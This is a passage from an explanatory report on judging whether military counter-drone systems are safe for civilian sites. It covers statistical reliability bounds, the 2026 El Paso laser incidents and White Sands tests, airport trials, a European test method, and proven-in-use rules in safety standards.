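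The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had even less data when it assessed an army air defence system. According to DOT&E's *IFPC INC 2*, the office based its judgement of effectiveness in one demonstration on two live missile flight tests. Even if both succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 78%. Soldiers also completed only 22 of 52 planned launcher reloads, because the reload vehicles were unreliable.

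Records from real operations can be larger. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* reports that the military had stopped 300 drones linked to drug cartels since the start of 2026, including 11 that a laser brought down in ten days. The report counts only successes, not failed attempts or legitimate aircraft that the defences disturbed, so it can't support the 1% limit on the failure rate that 300 trials without a failure would give. A record like this would need both missing counts before it could support a "proven in use" argument, in which past operation replaces part of the evidence that a safety standard requires.

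Nuclear engineers have run larger tests. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes the computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station. Testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on it to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. If the system never fails, that many tests are enough for 99% confidence in the claim, but the claim is still ten times weaker than one in 10,000.

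### When the mix of conditions changes

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for the mix of conditions in the test, so a buyer whose site has a different mix needs a new limit. Reweighting the test results for the new site, as in the transport formula, doesn't provide one when the system never failed, because every group then has a measured failure rate of zero and so does any weighted average.

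Let tᵢ be the share of demands under condition i in the test, sᵢ the share at the new site, and fᵢ the system's true failure rate under that condition. If fᵢ is the same in both places:

rate under the test mix = Σ tᵢ × fᵢ

rate at the new site = Σ sᵢ × fᵢ = Σ (sᵢ ÷ tᵢ) × tᵢ × fᵢ

Replacing every ratio sᵢ ÷ tᵢ with the largest one, R, can only increase the sum. Therefore:

rate at the new site ≤ R × rate under the test mix

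Suppose a system completes 300 military trials without failure, so its upper limit is 1%. Dense radio traffic was present in 5% of the trials, compared with 90% of demands at the waterworks. The ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18 for dense radio traffic and 10 ÷ 95, or about 0.1, for open country. R is the larger ratio, 18, so the limit rises from 1% to 18%.

The 15 trials among dense radio traffic lead to the same result. On their own, they support an upper limit of 3 ÷ 15 = 20% on the failure rate in that condition, and 90% of 20% is 18%. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, and an exact calculation lowers the 18% to about 16%.

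Bishop and Povyakalo derived this limit for reactor protection systems and interpret it as a reduction in the number of relevant tests. In the waterworks example, dividing the 300 trials by 18 leaves about 17 relevant ones, made up of all 15 among dense radio traffic and the equivalent of fewer than two of the 285 in open country. To return to a 1% limit, the system would need 255 more trials without failure, all among dense radio traffic. Another 10,000 trials in open country would leave the limit at 18%.

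Bishop and Povyakalo's example shows how much a rare type of demand can matter. A system passes 3,000 tests spread over five types of demand, which gives a limit of 0.1%, but only six of the tests cover the rarest type. If that type makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the limit rises to 4% by their exact calculation, or 5.1% by the simpler formula. Adding 300 tests of the rare type beforehand would have kept the limit to about 0.2%. Adding 300 tests of every type would have kept it at 0.1%, provided no type's share rose by more than ten percentage points.

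An army that expects to share its equipment with civilian agencies could use this method cheaply by adding tests in conditions that are rare at the front but common in towns.

### Trials that resemble one another

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. The assumption is reasonable for a reactor protection system, which engineers normally reset after each shutdown. It is doubtful for 40 drones that arrive together, because they face the same weather and crew, and the same radar in the same position. A favourable wind, for example, may make all 40 trials succeed.

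In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in the system, unless the assessor was confident enough in it beforehand. This happens because an unreliable system can also produce a long run of successes if conditions stay easy. For a buyer, 300 flights spread over many days, crews and locations are therefore much better evidence than 300 flights in one week at one range.

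### Adding what engineers know about the design

Unlike the rule of three, which uses only the trial results, Bayesian inference can take other evidence into account. An assessor first states how likely each possible failure rate is, given what is known about the design, and then updates those probabilities with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on those starting probabilities.

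Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to make only a limited statement that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million". The calculation then uses whichever set of starting probabilities, among all those consistent with that statement, gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to self-driving cars. When a system has had no failures, their result takes a simple form:

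odds that the claim is true = starting odds × ((1 − g) ÷ (1 − c))ⁿ

Here c is the failure rate in the claim, g is the lower rate that the designers aimed for, and n is the number of trials. The starting odds are the odds that the designers achieved g. In the least favourable case, a system that missed the target fails at a rate just above c, which makes the fault hardest to detect.

Suppose the waterworks wants to claim a rate below one in 10,000, and the designers aimed for one in a million. If the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded, the starting odds are 9:1. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19:1, so the trials must slightly more than double the odds. That takes about 7,500 trials without failure, a quarter of the number under the rule of three. An assessor who is only 10% confident in the design would need about 52,000. (The two methods define 95% confidence differently, so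 this compares the evidence each requires for a decision.)

Zhao and colleagues also asked how much safe driving in one city counts as evidence of safety in another. Their car has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death, enough to claim with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. How much more evidence it needs depends on how confident the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous for the car. The last column of the table applies their formula to a counter-drone system that has completed 7,500 military trials without failure.

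| Confidence that the new setting is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further trials for the counter-drone system |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 2,100 |
| 80% | 170 million | 19,000 |

With records of this length, earlier operation replaces all further testing only if the assessor is certain that the new setting is no worse. If the assessor is 99% confident, a longer record can also be enough. By the same formula, a car with about 93 million miles in the first city would need none in the second. If the assessor is 80% confident, the car needs more miles in the second city than it needed in the first, because the assessor has direct evidence about the design's performance in the first city but only a comparison for the second.

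If there is any doubt about that comparison, a longer record in the first setting eventually stops helping. An extremely long run without failure suggests that the first setting was exceptionally safe, which makes it more plausible that the second is worse. For the system whose share of demands that occur in dense radio traffic rises from 5% to 90%, even 80% confidence would be hard to justify.

### Logs that combine two kinds of failure

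A military log may record that a system failed four times in 50,000 decisions without recording how. For a counter-drone system, those failures could be four missed attackers or four harmless aircraft that it treated as hostile.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the effect of this missing detail. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or overlooking a danger. As long as the monitor has no failures, every version of their analysis requires the same number of correct decisions, so the missing detail makes no difference.

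The two analyses give diverging results after one failure. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. The analysis that separates the two kinds of failure requires about ten trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. The analysis that combines them requires about a thousandth as many, so anyone relying on it would declare the monitor safe far too early.

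The difference can even be infinite. Suppose the one observed failure is a needless intervention, and the assessor can't rule out that good monitors of this type never intervene needlessly. In the least favourable case, they never do, so this monitor must be bad, however many correct decisions follow. The assessor would miss this possibility if the log recorded only "one failure". To avoid the problem, the assessor needs separate evidence that even good monitors make both kinds of mistake at some minimum rate.

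If the records no longer show the type of each failure, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible split and use the lowest confidence. For example, two unexplained failures could be two missed threats, two false alarms or one of each. Salako and Muhammad used invented safety targets instead of real vehicle logs, so the thousandfold difference isn't a forecast for counter-drone systems. They also assumed that someone had correctly identified each failure. Failures are difficult to identify once a system has acted, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Similarly, nobody can observe what a jammed drone would have done otherwise.

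A combined count is even less useful when the setting changes. In the earlier example of a base under attack and a waterworks, the system made fewer total errors at the waterworks but twice as many false alarms, the errors that threaten legitimate aircraft.

### Could anyone ever meet these demands?

A manager could fairly object that no one will fly 30,000 legitimate aircraft past a jammer to test it. The Pentagon's testers accept a similar limit on their work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". Refusing all equipment that hasn't been tested that many times would also leave the waterworks undefended, which may be the greater danger if attacks are likely.

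The objection is right about trials alone, but other evidence can help support a safety claim. For example, engineers can directly measure a hardware filter that keeps a jammer out of the frequencies an air ambulance uses. DOT&E recommends combining data from several tests and using simulations that testers have checked against physical results. Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, but a simulator without gulls or delivery drones would leave out the situations that matter most at a waterworks.

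Evidence about the design is harder to obtain for machine learning, since engineers generally can't prove that a trained model is correct. Dong, Huang and colleagues, including researchers from Britain's defence laboratory, propose a partial solution in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They divide a safety target for the whole system into targets for its components. For a component that classifies objects, they then estimate the chance of a mistake from how often each kind of input occurs in use and how well the model handles small changes to those inputs. The estimate still depends on knowing the inputs at the new site.

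An independent safeguard can reduce the number of trials needed much further. Suppose the system wrongly flags fewer than one in 100 legitimate aircraft, and a guard who must approve each use of the jammer wrongly approves fewer than one in 100 of those cases. If the two mistakes are unrelated, the combined rate is below one in 10,000, and each part needs only about 300 trials without failure. But Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, caution that assessors can't be certain that two software channels fail independently. The same problem affects a guard who relies on the system's own camera. If the guard approves one in ten of the system's mistakes because they look convincing on screen, the combined limit rises to one in 1,000. A simple device that blocks the jammer whenever a nearby aircraft broadcasts its position would be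 less likely to share the model's mistakes, though it wouldn't protect aircraft that broadcast nothing.

The buyer can also give the system a more limited task. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, point out that autonomous vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as a crane inside a factory, are easier to assess than cars on public roads. A waterworks could install the sensors without the jammer and use them only to alert a guard. It would then need no claim about jamming aircraft, and 300 trials without failure in the site's mix of conditions would support a claim that the system misses at most one drone in 100.

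## What happened when military counter-drone systems met civilian aircraft?

In February 2026, officers of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a military laser near El Paso, a Texas city of nearly 700,000 people. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell called this the first known use of a counter-drone laser in the United States outside controlled conditions. According to two sources in CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*, the weapon had already seen military service overseas.

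That service had left open some questions that matter more near a city. Altman (2026) reports in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example* that Jason Mayes, a test official at US Northern Command, listed several of them at an experiment in October 2024: how far the beam goes beyond its target, how long it must stay on an object to damage it, and what it could do to passing aircraft, satellites or hikers on a hill.

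### Two harmless targets in Texas

The laser was a LOCUST, made by AeroVironment. The Army had lent it to CBP, whose officers had received military training on it. The FAA was still assessing the danger to other aircraft and, according to ASIS International, was due to discuss it with the Pentagon on 20 February.

CBP used the laser before that meeting, on an uncertain date before the night of 10 February. A US official told NPR that the officers had aimed at what they thought was a drug cartel's drone, but that it now appeared to have been a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026). The Associated Press reported instead that the laser hit nothing.

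The FAA responded by imposing a ten-day ban on all flights within 10 nautical miles of El Paso's airport, from the ground up to 17,999 feet, starting at 11:30 p.m. local time on 10 February, according to WHIO. It lifted the ban the next morning. By then, emergency medical flights had diverted to other airports, the city's mayor said (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

Nobody reported a damaged aircraft. Under a safety claim that covered only aircraft struck by the beam, the week would count as harmless, even though air ambulances could not use their nearest airport. The disruption came from the FAA's uncertainty about the laser, which better evidence could have reduced beforehand. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data the FAA needed for a risk assessment, according to a letter in the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration’s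 Failures* (2026). A Pentagon nominee told senators that the two sides had coordinated for 14 months and that the FAA's approval wasn't required.

About two weeks later, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to CBP near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Federal officials confirmed to CBS News, in *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*, that this happened on Wednesday, 25 February. Several reports give 26 February, but Duckworth's letter gives that as the date of the FAA's flight restriction.

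A preliminary internal report found that CBP had not told the military it was flying a drone there, so the soldiers treated the drone as unknown, according to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. In a joint statement, the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial flights.

Both known targets in February were harmless, if the balloon report is right, but two cases don't establish an error rate. Even if they were a random sample of everything the laser fired at, they would show only that more than about 22% of its targets were harmless, because at that share two harmless targets in a row would occur one time in 20. They are probably not a random sample, because a mistaken shot that closes an airport is more likely to make the news than a correct one over empty desert.

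The base rate, meaning the share of objects a laser crew meets that are hostile, is also unknown. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, according to WTOP's *FAA says proper use of anti-drone lasers that prompted Texas airspace closures* (2026). That is about 4,500 a month. The head of Northern Command had told lawmakers there were about 1,000 incursions a month. Neither figure is enough to calculate the base rate, because neither gives the number of balloons, birds and government drones in the same airspace.

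### How much of the laser is AI?

Public descriptions don't make clear how much of the LOCUST's tracking software uses machine learning. The Debrief lists a telescope, a rangefinder, several cameras and an infrared mode that switches rapidly between targets. Software can follow a warm object across an image with either a trained model or conventional signal processing. Holding the beam steady on a chosen point is ordinary control engineering.

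People still play a large part in the process. In a test that CBS News watched in September 2026, soldiers inside a vehicle used an Xbox controller to follow a small drone on a camera feed, then fired. As officials describe it, the laser's main safeguard for airliners also works like a fixed rule. The system shuts off if it receives an aircraft's position broadcast from the direction it is aiming.

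The Texas incidents are therefore weak evidence about AI and better evidence about how a crew responds to an ambiguous object when other agencies haven't told the crew who is flying. A fully automatic classifier would face the same problem, because a camera can't show who owns a drone.

The fixed shut-off rule should still work when the system moves from New Mexico to a city, if the receiver, antenna and settings stay the same, because aircraft broadcast in the same format in both places. The radar studies with new viewing angles and backgrounds showed that a trained model may not work as well after a move.

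### The White Sands tests

On 7 and 8 March, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force and the FAA tested an Army laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Task Force, FAA to Test Counter-Drone Laser*, the Pentagon had announced that the testers would measure the beam's effect on aircraft material, check the automatic shut-off, and gather data for an analysis of the danger to aircrews' eyes.

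The White Sands tests used the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, or AMP-HEL. AeroVironment had supplied that programme with vehicles carrying 20-kilowatt lasers, while CBP had used a laser mounted on a pallet. The two systems may have been nearly identical, but AeroVironment (2025) advertises a modular design that lets customers choose the laser's power, battery, cooling and external sensors. Anyone applying the White Sands results to another LOCUST would have to check which of these differed.

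The team brought the fuselage of a decommissioned Boeing 767 to the range to test the laser's effect on aircraft. A task force spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the team fired at it from the laser's maximum effective range for up to eight seconds and caused no structural damage (*Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test*, 2026). Colonel Scott McLellan, the task force's deputy director, said they had fired from various distances.

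A parked fuselage is in one way a harder test than a flying aircraft, because the testers could keep the beam on the same spot. An airliner landing at 250 kilometres an hour moves more than 500 metres in eight seconds, so it would pass through a beam aimed at a drone in about a second. If the metal withstood the test, it should also withstand a brief crossing at the same distance. But if a crew mistook the airliner for a threat, the laser would follow it, and the exposure could last longer than in the test.

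Distance also affects the result, because even a well-focused beam makes a wider spot farther away. In clear air, an aircraft at half the distance could receive about four times the intensity. The result from the maximum effective range is therefore more reassuring about an aircraft beyond the drone than about one between the drone and the laser. McLellan's "various distances" may have included much closer shots, but the military didn't release the results for each distance.

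On the second day, the testers flew several aircraft behind simulated targets to check the shut-off. The shut-off responds to Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), the signal airliners use to report their position. McLellan said the system prevented the operator from firing in several scenarios and at several ranges.

An unplanned shut-off seems to have impressed the officials most. The laser was tracking a simulated target, without firing, when it shut down, and the testers didn't at first know why. They found that the system had detected an aircraft on its way to Albuquerque, far beyond the weapon's reach. The aircraft had come within about one degree of where the laser was pointing. One degree is about 17 metres at a distance of one kilometre, or 1.7 kilometres at a distance of 100 kilometres.

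The encounter was unplanned, so it is good evidence that the shut-off works outside a prepared scenario. But it is only one event, and the public accounts don't give the total number of trials. Even 30 successful shut-offs in 30 attempts would not rule out a failure rate as high as about 10%. Engineers could strengthen the case without thousands of flights by checking the rule in the software and feeding recorded aircraft signals to the receiver.

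The same event suggests that a laser beside a busy airport may be unavailable for much of the day if it shuts off for aircraft it couldn't hit. ADS-B signals are also unencrypted, so an attacker might imitate an airliner to stop the laser from firing. A civilian buyer would need to know how often the safeguard leaves the site undefended and how often it fails to protect an aircraft.

### What the tests left open

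Some aircraft don't broadcast their position. US rules allow gliders and some light aircraft to fly without ADS-B in certain airspace, and military crews may turn it off. McLellan said that "unknown aircraft" took part in the tests, but the published accounts don't explain how the laser would recognise an aircraft that sends no signal. If it relies on its cameras and operator, the success of the shut-off provides little evidence of how well it would recognise such an aircraft.

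The shut-off would probably not have prevented either of the mistakes in Texas, because party balloons have no transmitter and small drones generally don't carry one for ADS-B. The White Sands tests addressed the FAA's main fear, that the laser would harm an airliner, but the February mistakes involved misidentifying much smaller objects.

Public information also did not settle how much danger the beam posed to pilots' eyes. A beam that leaves no mark on aluminium can still injure an eye or dazzle a pilot during a landing. The Pentagon had planned to collect data on this, but the results officials later described concerned structural damage and the shut-off. DefenseScoop noted that it was unclear whether the tests had covered all the technology that keeps an airliner flying.

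Coordination between agencies is harder to test on a range. At White Sands, the agencies had gathered for a planned event, but near Fort Hancock, the soldiers didn't know a government drone was in the air. In a more relevant trial, one agency would launch a drone without telling the laser crew, and testers would count how often the crew identified it before firing.

AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, drew a much broader conclusion, saying on the television programme *60 Minutes* that the tests showed this type of system "cannot and will not" defeat or harm a commercial airliner. A test at a few distances on one fuselage can support a claim about structural damage under those conditions, but not the claim that this type of system can never harm an airliner.

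### The April agreement and its critics

The FAA (2026) announced a safety agreement with the Pentagon on 10 April. The two agencies had completed a safety assessment after the March demonstrations and concluded that proper controls were in place. They said the lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft".

In the same announcement, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that the systems don't present an increased risk to the flying public. This is a stronger claim, because a risk can increase and still be acceptable, and because the flying public includes people in private aircraft as well as airline passengers. Neither version gives a level of harm, so an outsider couldn't check either against data. The assessment also began with one laser system, but the conclusion refers to "these systems".

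The military was equally positive. Brigadier General Matt Ross, then the task force's director, said the work was proving the technology safe and effective, and McLellan said the tests had met both of the FAA's objectives.

The FAA's conclusion deserves more weight than the manufacturer's. The agency had been worried enough to close a city's airspace two months earlier, and its job is to protect aircraft rather than to field lasers. But others can't build on its conclusion without the evidence behind it. The agencies didn't specify the safeguards when they announced the agreement. The task force declined to release the text, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026), but said it would use the same framework for any counter-drone system used in the United States.

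Lawmakers had focused on coordination between the agencies. After a closed briefing on 4 March, senators from both parties criticised the agencies for poorly coordinating their use of the systems (DefenseScoop, 2026). Cantwell wrote a week later that officials at the briefing had acknowledged serious failures between agencies. She said the first deployment had probably broken the law, and asked to see the FAA's risk analysis by 25 March. Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate.

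WTOP reported in April that Democratic senators still wanted detailed answers before they could be sure the lasers were safe, and that the FAA had not yet briefed Congress. The April announcement did promise that the Pentagon would continue to coordinate with the FAA. The safety conclusion therefore depends partly on that coordination, which the White Sands tests did not measure. Even if the beam were safe for airliners at every distance, a medical flight could still lose access to the airport nearest a hospital because one agency acted without warning the other.

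The agencies have since expanded the laser's role. By August, the Pentagon had approval to use high-energy lasers at critical facilities and was close to getting approval for high-power microwave weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon wants to deploy lasers, other counter drone tech in US* (2026). The head of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said on 12 August that the Pentagon would sign another agreement with the Department of Homeland Security and the FAA within days.

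Soldiers began using the laser against suspected cartel drones in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 August. An Army commander told CBS News that his unit checks the FAA's requirements before and after each use, which is some evidence that coordination had improved. The military reported that drone activity fell by roughly 75% within two weeks, but its officials accepted that cartels may have changed their routes. Even if the drop shows that the laser deters drones, it isn't evidence that the laser is safe for other aircraft.

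### Trials of commercial equipment at airports

The Texas laser had a military record before it reached civilian airspace. The best-known airport trials involved mainly commercial products, and public accounts of them don't give any product's earlier military scores. These trials can show how an airport affects drone sensors, but measuring how much of a system's military performance carries over to an airport would require scores for the same system from both military and airport tests.

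The FAA's early experience with counter-drone technology was poor. In July 2018 it sent US airports a letter about government tests of the systems, according to a December 2018 Insurance Journal article. Some systems lost sight of a drone when it stopped moving. Crowded radio bands made the signals between drones and their controllers hard, and sometimes impossible, to detect. False alarms were so frequent that monitoring the systems took large numbers of people. The FAA advised airports not to buy the systems.

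These results are old and would be a poor guide to a particular product on sale in 2026, but later trials found that the radio problem persisted. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing commercial detection systems at Miami's airport in August 2021 and at Los Angeles a year later. According to Defense Daily, Austin Gould, a senior TSA official, said that the systems generally worked well but that radio energy from airport radars and communications reduced their performance.

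Detection also depended on the make of the drone. Gould said the systems were very good at detecting drones from the Chinese company DJI, which have a predictable signal, but had trouble with others. A high overall detection rate could therefore reflect a test with many DJI drones. Most drones on the market are DJI's, so such a test may represent hobbyists fairly well, but it would not represent an attacker who chose or built a drone that the sensors weren't tuned to find.

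At Miami, people reported about 200 drone sightings in 2021, while equipment recorded more than 20,000 detections. Gould took this as a reason to rely on equipment rather than eyesight. The comparison suggests that people miss many drones, especially at night, but a detection isn't a confirmed drone, and one flight may produce several detections. Without an independent record of what was in the air, no one can calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from the 20,000 detections.

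The FAA set up a larger programme under a 2018 law that requires it to ensure counter-drone systems don't interfere with safe air traffic. The FAA's *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)* describes a plan to test at least ten systems at five airports, in Atlantic City, Syracuse, Columbus, Huntsville and Seattle. Testing began in February 2022 and was due to end in September 2023.

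62% of the technologies for detecting drones completed the FAA's testing programme, compared with 33% of those for stopping them, according to Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results*. These percentages measure only completion, and the FAA was still analysing how well the systems had performed. So few systems were involved that 33% could mean one out of three.

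The dropouts could distort the performance results when the FAA publishes them. If the weakest systems tended to leave early, the average for the rest would overstate how well the technology works. A buyer would need to know whether each system left for a commercial reason, such as its supplier running out of money, or a safety reason, such as its jammer disturbing an airport's radar.

At Eglin Air Force Base in July 2026, the TSA tested systems that detect drones and systems that stop them, while the FAA recorded radio emissions. The FAA's researchers also went to learn how the TSA runs such tests, according to Healey. Testers can switch on equipment at an air force base that they might not risk using near passengers, but the base's radio traffic may be unlike Miami's. If someone recorded the background signals at an airport, they could compare them with the FAA's recordings from Eglin to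 see which of the airport's radio conditions the tests had included.

### When the operator is on duty alone

Airport trials usually have specialists on hand, but a failure at a political rally shows what can happen without them. On 13 July 2024, the gunman who tried to kill Donald Trump in Pennsylvania first flew a drone for more than eight minutes without the Secret Service noticing. FedScoop's *Subpar Secret Service drone defense flagged in Trump assassination attempt report* summarises an inspector general's findings, published in 2026. The counter-drone system was not working during the flight, and a new network cable fixed it.

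The Secret Service had one inexperienced operator there. His training was an informal 20-minute session on setting up the system, which didn't cover faults. He hadn't tested it the day before, as agency policy required, and the manufacturer was slow to help because it had few staff at weekends.

Sensor quality made no difference that afternoon. Even a system that had detected 99% of drones in trials with trained crews would have missed this one. The inspector general's account covers one event, so a waterworks can't use it to estimate how often equipment will be out of order. But it does show that a safety or security claim needs a figure for how much of the time the system will work with the staff who will actually be there. For a waterworks with one night guard, a relevant trial would include equipment failures when few staff are available, such as a broken cable on a Sunday.

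### The European test method

Test organisers can make civilian trials easier to compare by agreeing on the flights and the scoring. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed a method for this in COURAGEOUS, a project with funding from the European Union's police fund. *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues, 2024) describes it. The method covers drone detection, tracking and identification (DTI) but not equipment that stops drones, so it offers no evidence about jamming or lasers.

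Testers start with a scenario that resembles the user's site, such as a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant or a stretch of border. They specify what needs protection, which drones to expect and how those drones will behave. The scenario also includes buildings, weather, birds, harmless drones and radio signals. During the trial, the testers record each drone's actual position and compare it with the system's output. They don't need to know how the system works inside.

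One useful measure is track spuriousness, the average number of tracks on the screen over time that don't correspond to a real object. If a system shows one false track for six minutes of every hour and none otherwise, the value is 0.1. A waterworks could use this figure even if no hostile drone ever came, provided that the test took place in similar surroundings.

The method's false alarm rate needs more care. Many testers use that term for the share of harmless objects that set off an alarm. Mohamoud and colleagues define it differently:

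false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all alarms

By this definition, the false alarm rate is 100% minus the precision, so it depends on how many hostile drones the testers fly. The system in the earlier example flagged 1% of harmless objects at both sites, but its false alarm rate would be 1% at the base under attack and 99% at the waterworks. A buyer who compared an American figure with a European one without checking the definitions could be badly misled.

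The final score is a weighted sum of the measures, each scored from 0 to 1, and users can give more weight to those that matter to them. This is convenient for ranking products, but a high score on one function can offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.95 for detection, 0.90 for tracking and 0.30 for identification totals 0.72 and ranks above one that scores 0.70 on all three. If the waterworks is mainly worried about mistaking a surveyor's drone for an attacker's, the higher-ranked system is the worse choice. To support a safety claim, the waterworks would do better to set a minimum identification score first and rank only the systems that reach it.

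The researchers first tried the method in a simulation, using simple models of detection systems whose strengths and weaknesses they already knew. They then processed the output of more than 20 systems, including radars, cameras and radio receivers, from two operational trials. The trials showed that testers could apply one scoring process to very different equipment. They were not meant to establish that any system was good enough for a particular site.

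The scores for individual systems are confidential under an agreement with the manufacturers, so a waterworks can copy the test method but can't look up a product's scores. It could still ask a supplier that took part to share its scores and a list of the drones and harmless objects in each flight.

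## When do safety standards accept a record of use elsewhere?

A waterworks that can't test a jammer on thousands of aircraft may ask whether the army's years of using the jammer could count instead. Engineers who build factories, cars, aircraft and nuclear plants face the same question when they want to reuse equipment that has worked well elsewhere. Their standards give some credit for past use, under conditions that vary by industry.

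### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a plant when it overheats. The automatic shut-off that stops a counter-drone laser from firing towards an airliner is a similar function. The standard normally requires evidence that developers followed a strict process to avoid design faults, which cause a failure whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. In a proven-in-use argument, a record of past operation replaces part of that evidence.

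*Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, an IEC explanation reprinted by the automation company Omron, sets out the requirements. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ in any way, the applicant must show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are unlikely enough. The claimed failure rate needs a sound statistical basis and adequate failure data. Assessors also consider how complex and novel the equipment is, and what would happen if it failed. Only the functions that meet these requirements receive credit, so a drone detector's good record wouldn't extend to its jammer.

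Even with a perfect record, the applicant must calculate the rate of random hardware failures, follow the standard's rules on hardware design, and show that the system responds safely when it detects a fault.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the records a user needs, including logged hours for each device, a history of firmware revisions, and a failure log that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. The user keeps overall responsibility even if a supplier does the assessment. A waterworks therefore couldn't rely on a seller's statement that the army was satisfied with a system.

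ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, has its own proven-in-use rules. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a candidate component can come from another vehicle model, another safety-related industry or the general market. A military origin wouldn't rule a component out. However, the component's incident rate must be below a set limit, which is one incident per billion hours for ASIL D, the most demanding safety level.

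Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains the calculation behind the hours the two standards require. It is the rule of three with hours in place of trials, adjusted for the required confidence. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The table assumes no failures, and its last column shows how long 100 systems running continuously would take to accumulate the required hours.

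| Standard and level | Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Hours needed | Time for 100 systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 1 per 10 million hours | 95% | 30 million | 34 years |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 1 per 10 million hours | 99% | 46 million | 53 years |
| ISO 26262, same rate | 1 per 10 million hours | 70% | 12 million | 14 years |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | 1 per billion hours | 70% | 1.2 billion | 1,370 years |

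SIL 2 permits up to one dangerous failure per million hours, so the IEC figures are ten times stricter than the level requires. Analog Devices suggests this may be because a single component should account for only a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole safety function.

A record of use can make a system look more reliable than it is. A supplier may count hours for units that sat in storage as spares, and users may not report a glitch that disappears when they restart the machine. A backup can also hide the failure of the component it takes over from.

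*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) criticised the annex of IEC 61508 that covers these calculations as sparse and sometimes misleading. IEC has revised the annex for the standard's third edition, adding explanations and examples (IEC, 2026). Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC has not yet published it.

### Aircraft and nuclear plants

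DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, calls a record of earlier use "product service history". An applicant can get some certification credit for this record by showing that it gives equivalent safety. The applicant has to identify the software version used, any changes made during the period, and the hours of operation. Users must have reported problems reliably. The earlier use must also resemble the proposed one, including in the functions that the new aircraft will depend on, and any differences require further verification. DO-178C sets no universal number of hours, so the applicant has to justify the length of the record to the certification authority.

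US aviation law gives more direct credit for military acceptance of a whole aircraft. Under section 21.25 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA can issue a restricted-category certificate for an aircraft type that a US armed force has accepted and that was later modified for a special purpose, such as spraying crops, fighting forest fires or patrolling power lines. Former Army Black Hawk helicopters fight wildfires under this rule. The type does not have to meet the full civil airworthiness standards, but it must have no feature that makes it unsafe when operated under the limits set for its intended use.

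Under those limits, operators may not fly a restricted-category aircraft over densely populated areas, in congested airways or near busy passenger airports without a waiver or special permission. The FAA therefore accepts the military's judgement of the aircraft but keeps the aircraft away from most of the people it could hurt. Similar terms could allow a counter-drone system at a remote reservoir but not at a waterworks in the middle of El Paso.

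Nuclear plants sometimes need commercial parts because no supplier makes a suitable part under a nuclear quality programme. In the United States, a plant can use such a part in a safety role after commercial-grade dedication. Engineers identify the part's critical characteristics, which are the properties it needs to perform its safety function, and verify them by inspection, testing or analysis. They can also use surveys of the maker's quality controls, inspections at the factory and the part's performance record.

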